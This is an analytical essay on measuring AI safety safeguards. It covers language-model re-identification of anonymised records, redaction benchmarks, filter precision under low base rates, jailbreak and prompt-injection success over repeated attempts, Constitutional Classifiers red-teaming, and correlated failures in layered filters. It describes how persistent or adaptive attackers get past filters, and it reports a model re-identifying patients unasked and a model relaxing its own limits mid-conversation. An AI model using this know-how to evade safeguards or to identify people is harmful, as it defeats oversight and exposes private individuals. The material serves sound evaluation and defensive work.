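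Three of the models identified between 15% and 28% of the full set of 822 people without web access, using what they had learned in training. This slightly weakens the case for secure research environments, since a language model installed there would contain some outside data. This mainly concerns patients with a public profile, because a model's training data is unlikely to include much about anyone else.

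Attackers also need less skill than they used to. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix attack using language models with plain instructions instead of a purpose-built program. It used pools of 1,000 subscribers, far fewer than in the original release. When the attacker knew only two of a subscriber's ratings, with errors in some of the ratings and dates, GPT-5 picked the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older program. Claude 4.5 did worse than the older program, at 53%.

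Ko and colleagues then studied web searches that the internet company AOL had published in 2006 without users' names. They chose 40 search histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and left out any in which users had obviously searched for themselves. A language model with web access proposed identities, and the researchers corroborated 10 of them from public sources.

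In a further test with constructed data, models received an ordinary analysis task that did not involve identifying anyone. Claude 4.5 still linked the anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A researcher using a model this way could therefore learn a patient's identity without trying to, and rules against deliberate re-identification do not cover that risk.

### Testing redaction by attacking it

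Researchers can test a de-identification tool by attacking its output and counting the people they identify, rather than by measuring its recall. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach because recall usually weights every identifier equally. A tool that removes a patient's sex and leaves the birth date has the same recall as one that does the reverse, but the birth date is far more revealing.

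They drew real combinations of details, such as birth date, occupation and state, from US census survey data. They added invented names and contact details, then had GPT-4.1 write medical conversations, chatbot sessions and meeting transcripts containing one direct identifier and five indirect ones. After each redaction tool had processed the texts, GPT-4.1 tried to infer what was missing. The researchers counted a person as re-identified in either of two cases:

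- The model recovered a direct identifier.
- The indirect details it recovered gave a better than one-in-five chance of picking the right person from the whole US population, using the formula from Rocher and colleagues.

The attacker re-identified an average of 44% of people across 12 de-identification tools when the text gave their details in a standard form, and 69% when it used unusual spellings or wording. When the text only implied the indirect details, the tools reduced the rate slightly, from 32% to 28%.

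A model that removes almost all direct identifiers can still leave people identifiable. Using a redaction prompt written by Anthropic, GPT-4.1 missed only 1% of direct identifiers in texts that contained one standard direct identifier and nothing else. In the main test, which added five indirect details, the attacker re-identified 26% of people after the same model had redacted the text. Most of the failures on standard text came from indirect details.

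Krčo and colleagues included only people whose five indirect details would give an attacker at least a 90% chance of a correct match. The results therefore apply to people who are unusually easy to identify, and are more useful for comparing tools than for estimating the risk in a typical file. They may also understate what an attacker with a newer model could do, because the researchers used GPT-4.1 after GPT-5 often refused the task. The test is specific to the United States, and a detail that is rare there may be common elsewhere. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) adapts the test to Malaysian population data.

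One redaction method has a language model try to infer personal details from a text, then rewrites the text until the model fails. When Krčo and colleagues told the method which 15 kinds of detail to hide, the attacker re-identified 2% of people from standard text. When they named just five of the 15, chosen at random, the rate was 44%. With the general list that Presidio uses, it was 56%. Like ordinary redaction, the method protected people only against the clues that someone had thought to list.

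*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tries to remove that weakness by first having a model with web search look for the identifying details in each text. Other models then rewrite those passages and check how much useful information is left. The researchers tested the method against three attacking models on 53 of the Anthropic interviews, all of which an earlier attack had linked to a person or a small group. They also measured how many pairs of facts about the participants' backgrounds and answers a reader could still recover.

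| Method | Interviews identified out of 53, depending on the attacker | Paired facts still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with minimal instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier rewriting method with a fixed list | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| New method, details chosen for each text | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
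| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0.0% |

The new method did better than the earlier one on both measures but still lost about a quarter of the information. For a study of rare diseases, that quarter might include the facts that matter most. Differential privacy prevented every identification, but only by making the text useless. The sample is small, and the team that designed the method also ran the attacks.

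Results also depend on what the attacker is trying to recover. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that, in a trial of 100 queries, a language model recovered 1.53% of the values hidden behind visible placeholders and none of those replaced with realistic substitutes. These very low rates cover only the recovery of the original values. Someone might still identify the person from the rest of the text.

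An attack test, like a recall test, is valid only for the conditions it was run under. After one version of the new method rewrote the interviews, Gemini 3 Flash identified none of the 53 participants, while GPT-5.4 Mini identified seven from the same text. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing against several models before release, and they do not claim that their method will withstand future ones. A hospital that keeps its notes in a secure environment can repeat the test when a stronger model appears and remove more information if necessary.

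## Base rates and the meaning of a flag

A safety filter's precision, the chance that a flag is right, depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common harmful exchanges are in the traffic. Identifiers make up about one word in 28 of a typical set of clinical notes, but the most dangerous requests to an AI system may be thousands of times rarer. When a filter looks for something that rare, most of its flags can be false even if it has high recall and a low false positive rate.

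### One filter and a million exchanges

Suppose people have a million exchanges with an AI system, and 10 of them are harmful. A filter with 95% recall flags 9.5 of the 10 on average. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags about 50,000 of the 999,990 harmless exchanges, so about one in 5,300 flagged exchanges is harmful.

If the developer cuts the false positive rate to 0.05% without losing any recall, the filter raises about 500 false flags, a hundredth as many as before, but still only about 2% of its flags are correct.

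A filter that never flags anything would be wrong about only the 10 harmful exchanges, so its accuracy on this traffic would be 99.999%. That is higher than the accuracy of the first working filter (95%) or the second (99.95%).

The same calculation works for any filter. If r is recall, f is the false positive rate and π is the base rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The numerator is the share of all exchanges that are harmful and flagged, and the denominator is the share flagged for any reason. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of a flag given a harmful exchange into the chance of a harmful exchange given a flag. With recall fixed at 95%, the formula gives these results:

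| Base rate | Precision with a 5% false positive rate | Precision with a 0.05% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.19% | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 1.9% |

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes an imaginary detector of AI-written essays with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate. If AI wrote 1% of 10,000 essays, the detector flags 95 of those 100 essays and 495 of the other 9,900, so a flag is right 16% of the time. If AI wrote half of them, it flags 4,750 correctly and 250 wrongly, so a flag is right 95% of the time. A teacher therefore can't tell how likely a flag is to be right without some idea of how many students in the class use AI.

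Some detectors display a percentage, such as "98% AI-generated". Schnell points out that this may be, for example, the estimated share of sentences that resemble AI writing, rather than the probability that AI wrote the essay, which is what the teacher wants to know. Even if the developer did calibrate the percentage as a probability, it depends on how common AI-written essays were in the calibration data.

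### How strong a flag has to be

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false positive rate, or how many times likelier the filter is to flag a harmful exchange than a harmless one. Then

odds that a flag is right = likelihood ratio × odds that an exchange is harmful

The first filter has a likelihood ratio of 19 and the second 1,900. With 10 harmful exchanges in a million, the odds that an exchange is harmful are 1 to 99,999 before any flag. A flag from the second filter raises them to 1,900 to 99,999, or about 1 to 53.

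Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turns this around to calculate how large the likelihood ratio must be. For precision of at least α, it must be at least

α / (1 − α) × (1 − π) / π

At a 1% base rate, flags are right at least half the time only if a true case is at least 99 times more likely to be flagged than a false one. For flags to be right 90% of the time, this likelihood ratio must be at least 891. If 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, even 50% precision requires a ratio of 99,999, so a filter that caught every harmful exchange could flag only about one harmless exchange in 100,000. Raising recall from 95% to 100% increases the ratio by only about 5%, so nearly all the improvement has to come from fewer false positives.

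Pollanen examines software that US courts use to assess whether defendants are likely to commit violence if released before trial. In most places, police rearrest 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony. At a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of 32 to be right half the time, but published evaluations suggest that current tools achieve about 2 to 6. In data from one Florida county, the "high risk" label from a tool called COMPAS had a ratio of 4.3. It was right 47% of the time because a broad definition of violent reoffending gave a base rate of 17.3%. At 3%, it would be right about 12% of the time.

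The main objection is that courts detain the most dangerous people, so the rate among those released is too low. Pollanen replies that even if the base rate were doubled to 6%, the required ratio would still be about 16.

Developers often recalibrate a tool by rescaling its scores so that the stated probabilities match what actually happens. Pollanen shows that this can't make a flag more informative, because the tool still ranks the cases in the same order. A stricter threshold can raise the likelihood ratio, but the tool then usually misses more cases.

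### Test sets with too many harmful examples

Safety tests often contain about as many harmful examples as harmless ones. This is sensible for measuring recall, since a random sample of real traffic might contain no harmful examples. But it greatly inflates precision. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) used language models to judge whether other models' answers contained hidden intentions, such as manipulation, which were present in half of the test cases. When the researchers recalculated GPT-4.1's precision for lower base rates, it fell in every category and collapsed at a base rate of 5%. They call high precision "an artefact of high prevalence".

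Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, tested filters on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users of AI systems. Their percentages imply these counts:

| Filter | Prompts flagged | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 78% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 14% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 11% |
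| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 8% |

Bielik Guard and Qwen3Guard each correctly flagged 66 prompts, but Bielik Guard also raised 19 false flags and Qwen3Guard raised 515. The comparison is not exact, because the annotators judged each filter by its own definition of harmful content. Wróbel and colleagues also developed Bielik Guard themselves. At least 2% of the prompts were harmful under Bielik Guard's definition, which includes vulgar language. The base rate would be much lower for a filter that targets only instructions for making weapons.

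On a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, Bielik Guard had 98.5% precision and 55.7% recall. Every prompt in that set was harmful, so a flag could be wrong only if it was for the wrong kind of harm. Bielik Guard's recall on the real prompts is unknown because the annotators checked only those that at least one filter had flagged.

The choice of test set can also change which filter looks best. *Baszta* (2026), a paper about another Polish filter, compared some of the same systems on two sets, one 43.7% harmful and the other entirely harmful. Filters that flag a lot of text tend to score well on such sets because much of what they flag is harmful, but they can have very low precision on ordinary traffic. *Baszta* concludes that neither ranking can replace the other.

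Bielik Guard also shows that a stricter threshold can reduce false flags but miss more toxic prompts. An earlier version flagged 110 of the 3,000 prompts, 74 of them correctly. After the developers adjusted its threshold for crime, it raised 17 fewer false flags and eight fewer correct ones. Precision rose from 67% to 78%, while recall on the toxic prompts fell from 70.2% to 55.7%.

The precision formula also assumes that the false positive rate stays the same when the traffic changes, which is often untrue. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. One detector had an F1 above 98% on text similar to its training data, but it wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts about security. The researchers chose those prompts to be difficult, so the figure does not estimate the rate in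 everyday use, but it suggests that people who ask about computer security for work would see many more false flags than the average user.

The same can happen to people who write in a second language. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which seven AI-text detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged only 11.6%, even though AI had now helped write them. Those detectors are now old, and another team found no such disadvantage for non-native speakers with detectors built for essays from a single standardised exam.

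### Why the base rate is hard to know

A developer needs the base rate to predict precision, but the base rate is hard to measure for the rarest harms. In a post about how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, OpenAI says signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. It expects its estimates to change as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change.

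If the developer counted every flag from the second filter as a harmful exchange, they would estimate about 510 among the million exchanges, when there were only 10. They could subtract the expected number of false flags, but they would need to know the false positive rate very precisely. If it were 0.049% instead of 0.05%, the filter would raise 10 fewer false flags, and 10 is also the total number of harmful exchanges. Reading a random sample avoids this problem, but a person who read 10,000 of the exchanges would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing harmful.

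Developers can still report what precision would be under different assumed base rates. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends that evaluators of systems that try to stop impersonation in video and voice calls report precision with an explicit base rate. This is more useful than a single precision figure from a balanced test because buyers can compare the assumed rate with the rate in their own traffic.

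### How much harmful content gets through

The base rate also determines how many harmful requests an AI system answers. Yu and colleagues estimate this by multiplying the share of harmful test requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × base rate

They took the base rates from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. For Claude 3 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, the formula gives these estimates:

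| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Requests not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by about four percentage points, but the model answers nearly ten times as many requests for sexual content as for violence because users ask for sexual content far more often.

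The refusal rates here come from the paper's appendix, because two of the four results in its main table do not follow from the formula. That table lists violence and extremism with a refusal rate of 80.6% and an estimated frequency of 0.0115, and sexual content with 84.8% and 0.0012. With those refusal rates, the formula gives about 0.0015 for violence and extremism and 0.009 for sexual content. The two categories' refusal rates and results appear to have been swapped, since the appendix lists them the other way round and its figures fit the formula. A reader of the main table alone would conclude that violence and extremism was a much larger problem than sexual content.

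Yu and colleagues present the estimates as an illustration because WildChat's users may not be typical. They also assume that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts. Like a pass-fail rate, their method does not account for how severe each failure is.

The harm from a given failure rate also depends on how many people use the system. In a demonstration benchmark on teenagers' mental health, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, but the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude.

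### When a flag only triggers a second look

Low precision can be acceptable if a flag only leads to a human review. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes for each flagged exchange. The filter with a 0.05% false positive rate would create about 17 hours of work per million exchanges, or less than two hours for each harmful exchange it found. That seems like little work for discovering a planned attack. A 5% false positive rate would create nearly 1,700 hours of work, or about 175 for each harmful exchange.

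The first flag also makes the reviewer's job easier, because about one flagged exchange in 54 is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 overall. But reviewers make mistakes too. If they confirmed 95% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, they would confirm about nine harmful exchanges and 25 harmless ones. Nearly three-quarters of the confirmed flags would still be wrong, so a flag that has passed human review may not be strong enough evidence for a serious penalty.

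Many filters block text automatically, without further review. As Shire and Kim note, a request blocked at the input never reaches the main model, which might have correctly classified it as harmless. Wróbel and colleagues warn that too many false flags can lead users to turn off a safety feature. Ho and colleagues say that an extra check may be acceptable in one setting and too disruptive in another, so evaluators should define unnecessary intervention separately for each setting.

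School monitoring shows the burden of false flags in practice. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, analysed records from Lawrence, Kansas, where the company Gaggle's software scans students' accounts for signs of danger. In ten months it flagged more than 1,200 incidents, almost two-thirds of which school officials judged to be nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. The precision, just over a third, is high compared with that for the million exchanges, and about four alerts a day is not much to read. Officials also credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

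But the false alarms also harmed students. The school called members of a photography class to the principal's office because the software had wrongly detected nudity in their pictures, which it had already deleted. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

A flag can have much worse consequences when the law leaves little time to review it. Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to police immediately. After Gaggle's software flagged a 13-year-old girl's offensive joke in a chat with friends, police arrested her the same morning, and according to her mother she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended, which was to let staff step in before a problem reached the police.

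A second review may not protect the person flagged, even when it reaches the right answer. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports on a lawsuit over a system that searches video from more than 7,000 school cameras in Baltimore County, Maryland, for guns. Staff at Omnilert, the company that makes the system, review alerts before passing them to the school. In October 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a ride home, one of them eating a bag of Doritos, when police officers allegedly ordered them to their knees at gunpoint and handcuffed them, even though someone had already cancelled the alert.

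A false flag in a pretrial detention decision can keep someone in jail for weeks or months. Pollanen calculates that, with a likelihood ratio of 4 and a 3% base rate, courts would have to detain about nine flagged defendants to prevent one violent offence. False flags can also be more common in some groups. Among the Florida defendants who did not go on to reoffend violently, COMPAS had labelled 14.2% of Black defendants as high risk for violence, compared with 4.9% of white defendants. Pollanen suggests that heavier policing contributes to such gaps by giving people longer records even if they are no more likely to be violent, but the Florida figures alone cannot establish the cause.

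## Repeated attempts and combined filters

If a safety filter blocks a harmful request, the user can reword it and try again. A developer who thinks the filter misses too much can add a second one. People often estimate the effect of retries or a second filter by multiplying the probabilities of the individual results, which is correct only if the results are independent. In practice they rarely are, and the estimate can be much too high or much too low.

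### Trying again

A filter with a 5% miss rate stops a single harmful request 95% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95^n. That chance is 51% for 14 attempts and 95% for 59. The same formula gives the chance that a note keeps at least one identifier.

| Miss rate per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance of success | Attempts for a 95% chance |
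|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

A person could make 59 attempts in an afternoon, and a program could make thousands. The formula doesn't account for the provider, which might notice a long run of blocked requests and close the account.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but a filter usually gives the same text the same score, so repeating an identical request gains little. Some requests are also consistently harder to get through than others. Suppose a filter never misses half of all harmful requests and misses the other half 10% of the time. Its average miss rate is 5%, but someone who makes 59 attempts at a randomly chosen request succeeds about 50% of the time, rather than the 95% the formula predicts. Whenever the miss rate varies between requests but stays fixed for each one, the formula can overstate the chance of success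 but never understates it.

Attackers who learn from their failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. If their chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, they have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Attackers can also improve their chances by choosing which requests to try. In the example above, an attacker who knows which requests the filter sometimes misses needs only 14 attempts for a 77% chance of success.

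An average over fixed test prompts is a poor guide to how often someone who keeps trying will succeed. A filter that lets through 50 of 1,000 test prompts scores 95%, whether or not those 50 have anything in common. If they all use the same method, anyone who knows it may get through nearly every time, but if they have nothing in common, an attacker has to keep guessing.

### Results by number of attempts

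Some published results now show how attack success rates grow with repeated attempts. Most concern prompt injection through material the AI system reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives figures from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the test report Anthropic published when it released the model. The last column below shows the success rate for repeated attempts, calculated from the single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent.

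| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

Success grew more slowly than the formula predicts. If attempts on Opus 4.6 had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but the actual rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts. The most likely explanation is that some test scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Even so, a buyer who saw only the 4.7% figure would have had little idea that persistent attackers succeed 63% of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate for Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%.

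The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. None of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack program succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. It also reports that success rates differed roughly tenfold between settings.

Newer models resist these attacks much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. No attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. However, attackers can keep working on a model long after its developer publishes the test results.

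A user can also make many attempts within one long conversation. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the model gave a harmless answer to 99.9% of single harmful prompts about child safety, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer test conversations on the subject. If each message had an independent 0.1% chance of a bad answer, a conversation would need about 170 messages to have a 16% chance of at least one bad answer.

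The two percentages come from different grading rules, so some of the gap may reflect stricter marking. But Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation, which a test of single prompts cannot detect. Both figures apply to the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives it. With the default instructions on Anthropic's website, the model behaved appropriately in all the child safety conversations.

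### Constitutional Classifiers: from a percentage to hours of work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Two papers published a year apart show how the company's measures of success changed.

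In January 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a model blocked over 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts with the filters, compared with 14% without them. These attempts used methods that had not been used to reword and disguise the training examples. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

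The paper's other main result came from about 183 active testers, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on the great majority of questions in a field. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one. Nobody found a method that made the model answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

But the testers attacked an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a public product. The 0.38% figure comes from a different version, which used a smaller model for its filters and covered only chemical weapons. An improved version covering the prototype's whole subject range refused about 1.74%. A reader who combines "3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" with "0.38% more refusals" is therefore merging results from two different systems. Sharma and colleagues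 distinguish the versions in their abstract, but a short summary could easily lose the distinction.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much effort it took to defeat the filters by dividing the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found by the number of queries testers sent. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer.

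| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt version of the 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

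This measure fixes much of what was wrong with the percentage, because the testers could adapt and had a financial incentive to. It also makes the older filters look much better than "95% blocked" does, which implies that one attempt in 20 succeeds. Testers needed about 53,000 queries per high-risk vulnerability in the rebuilt version. The gap is large mainly because the two measures define success differently. An attempt in the automated test could succeed by extracting a quarter of the relevant topics for one question, but a high-risk vulnerability has to work on most of the questions.

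Testing time is easier to interpret than the number of queries, though it depends on who is testing. For the rebuilt 2025 design, testers found four methods that got answers to all eight questions, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one such method for the single combined filter, after 100 hours. For the final version, they found none in an estimated 1,736 hours. The one high-risk vulnerability in that version took 30 hours to find and did not work on every question.

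The versions can be compared only approximately. The final rate is very uncertain because it is based on one vulnerability. The filters also guarded different models, and before testing the last two versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed how it paid testers.

A more important limitation is that the rate depends on the testers' ability. The paid testers found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The rate of 0.00878 was correct for the people who took part, but a well-resourced attacker could achieve a higher one. The paper gives no results from such experts for the final version.

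A discovery rate also doesn't measure what happens after a discovery. The first person to find a universal jailbreak may need 30 hours, but if they publish it, the next person needs only minutes. The harm then depends on how quickly the developer notices and retrains the filter.

Refusals also fell by only about a third on a like-for-like comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, a reduction of 87%, but their own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The final version refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones did. Its main advantage over them is efficiency, since it needs about one-fortieth of the computing power of the single combined filter.

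An attacker who gets past a filter does not always get the model's full ability. Cunningham and colleagues tried two successful attack methods on a test of difficult science questions, and the model's score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. These drops are somewhat reassuring, but the difference between them suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

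Assuming independence can also make a filter look stronger than it is. To illustrate how much their filters might hinder a weapons project with many steps, Sharma and colleagues assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, independently of the others. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step of a ten-step project would then be 0.6%. But a method that works on one question often works on the next, and if an attacker who succeeded at one step always succeeded at the rest, the chance would be 60%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification and don't offer the model as a precise estimate.

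### Adding a second filter

Suppose a developer has two filters, each with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate. If their errors are independent, the result depends on how the developer combines them:

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 95% | 5% |
| Block if either filter flags | 99.75% | 9.75% |
| Block only if both filters flag | 90.25% | 0.25% |

The 99.75% figure makes layered protection sound attractive, but the layering also produces nearly twice as many false alarms. Maier and colleagues found the same tradeoff when they combined 13 detectors.

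Many systems use a version of the last rule to save money. In Anthropic's final system, an inexpensive first stage checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a more expensive second stage. The second stage cannot catch harmful text that the first stage misses, so the developer has to set a low threshold for flagging in the first stage.

If either filter can block, the combined miss rate is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the items that the first one missed. That last number is often much worse than the second filter's average. If both filters miss exactly the same items, the second adds nothing and recall stays at 95%. If they never miss the same item, recall is 100%. Between those extremes, for two filters with the same miss rate m and a correlation of ρ (rho) between their misses,

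combined miss rate = m² + ρm(1 − m)

A fairly modest correlation of 0.3 lowers the combined recall from 99.75% to 98.3%, so the two filters miss almost seven times as many harmful items as they would if their errors were independent.

Sharma and colleagues used a sample of their testers' prompts to measure the effect of adding filters to their prototype. With only the model's own safety training, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. A filter on the user's input reduced this to 2%, and a second filter on the model's output reduced it to 0.5%. The second filter was well worth having, even though about a quarter of the attacks that got past the first also got past it.

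Layers can share a weakness unrelated to either filter's accuracy. During the prototype's testing, one report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software fault that let users receive some text after the output filter had flagged it. Testing the filter alone would not have revealed the fault.

### A second check that found two of 271

Morpheus, the Greek de-identification program, has a second check that Rorris and colleagues deliberately kept separate from the main program. It scans the outgoing text for anything that still looks like an identifier and flags the document for a person to review. The check flagged two of the 271 identifiers that the main program missed, which raised the share removed or flagged from 96.59% to 96.61%. An independent check with 95% recall would have flagged about 257 of them.

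The main reason is that the check looks for text with a recognisable shape, such as a telephone number or an e-mail address. The main program is already very good at those, and had removed 1,045 of 1,047 telephone numbers. What it left behind was mostly hospital names and fragments of dates, which have no fixed shape. Only seven of the 271 residuals belonged to a type that the second check scans for:

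| Residual | Number | Flagged | Reason for the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone number | 2 | 2 | |
| Postcode | 2 | 0 | No label or town name beside it, which the rule required |
| Labelled street address | 3 | 0 | The rule did not include the label that the notes used |

The three street addresses show how two layers can fail together. The second check used the same street-address rule as the main program, so a gap in that rule affected both.

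Rorris and colleagues chose not to give the second check the main program's list of hospitals, because it would then have failed on the same names as the main program. They wrote that "a second opinion drawn from the same knowledge is not a second opinion". That is a good reason not to share the list, but keeping the check separate did not give it another way to recognise hospitals.

Human review adds limited protection because users have to review only the documents that the second check flags. Nobody would look for the other 269 residuals unless the check mistakenly flagged something else in the same document or a cautious user chose to review it anyway.

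The count of two in 271 understates the result in one respect, however. The two telephone numbers it caught were among only three complete patient-linked details left in the notes, and those three were the most likely to matter.

### Why separate systems make the same mistakes

Engineers had hoped since the 1970s that independently written programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random test cases.

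Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 test cases. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. Some inputs were harder than others, so programmers who had never spoken to each other got the same ones wrong. Using several programs would still have reduced failures, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates suggests.

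Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even across developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

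Neither study tested safety filters, so the 60% can't be used directly in the formula for combined recall. But the trend is a problem for any plan to have one strong model check another, and using models from different companies may not solve it.

The Houston study of children's cancer notes found the same pattern in de-identification. Models from several developers were all weakest on the hospital's local names and codes. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements that used more than one model call or combined models. Some had a model search its own output for anything it had missed. Others had a second model check the first one's work, or paired two models that tended to make different errors.

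The best of these arrangements had an F1 score of about 91%, the same as a single model with good instructions. An arrangement could still have had higher recall and lower precision than the single model, and the comparison covered only the ten notes with corrected answers. But the result makes sense, because a second model that knows no more about the hospital than the first is likely to miss the same local names.

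### Combinations that do work

The best evidence for combining filters comes from filters that examine different things. Cunningham and colleagues built ordinary filters, which read the text, and a probe, which is a simple calculation on the numbers that the guarded model produces internally as it writes an answer. They compared the probe with two ordinary filters of different sizes on about 7,000 exchanges from human testing.

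The two ordinary filters ranked the exchanges similarly by suspicion. The probe's ranking was less similar to the larger filter's, even though the researchers had trained all three on similar data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger filter stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining the two ordinary filters, which takes more compute to run. The researchers set every system to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations, so the combination with the probe did not stop more attacks by blocking more harmless text overall.

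Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which tends to make the result look better than it is. This probably made little difference, because equal weights were nearly optimal. They also used a fixed set of past attacks, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to the new combination. The later human testing partly addresses this second problem, because the final version, which combines the probe with an ordinary filter, had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities.

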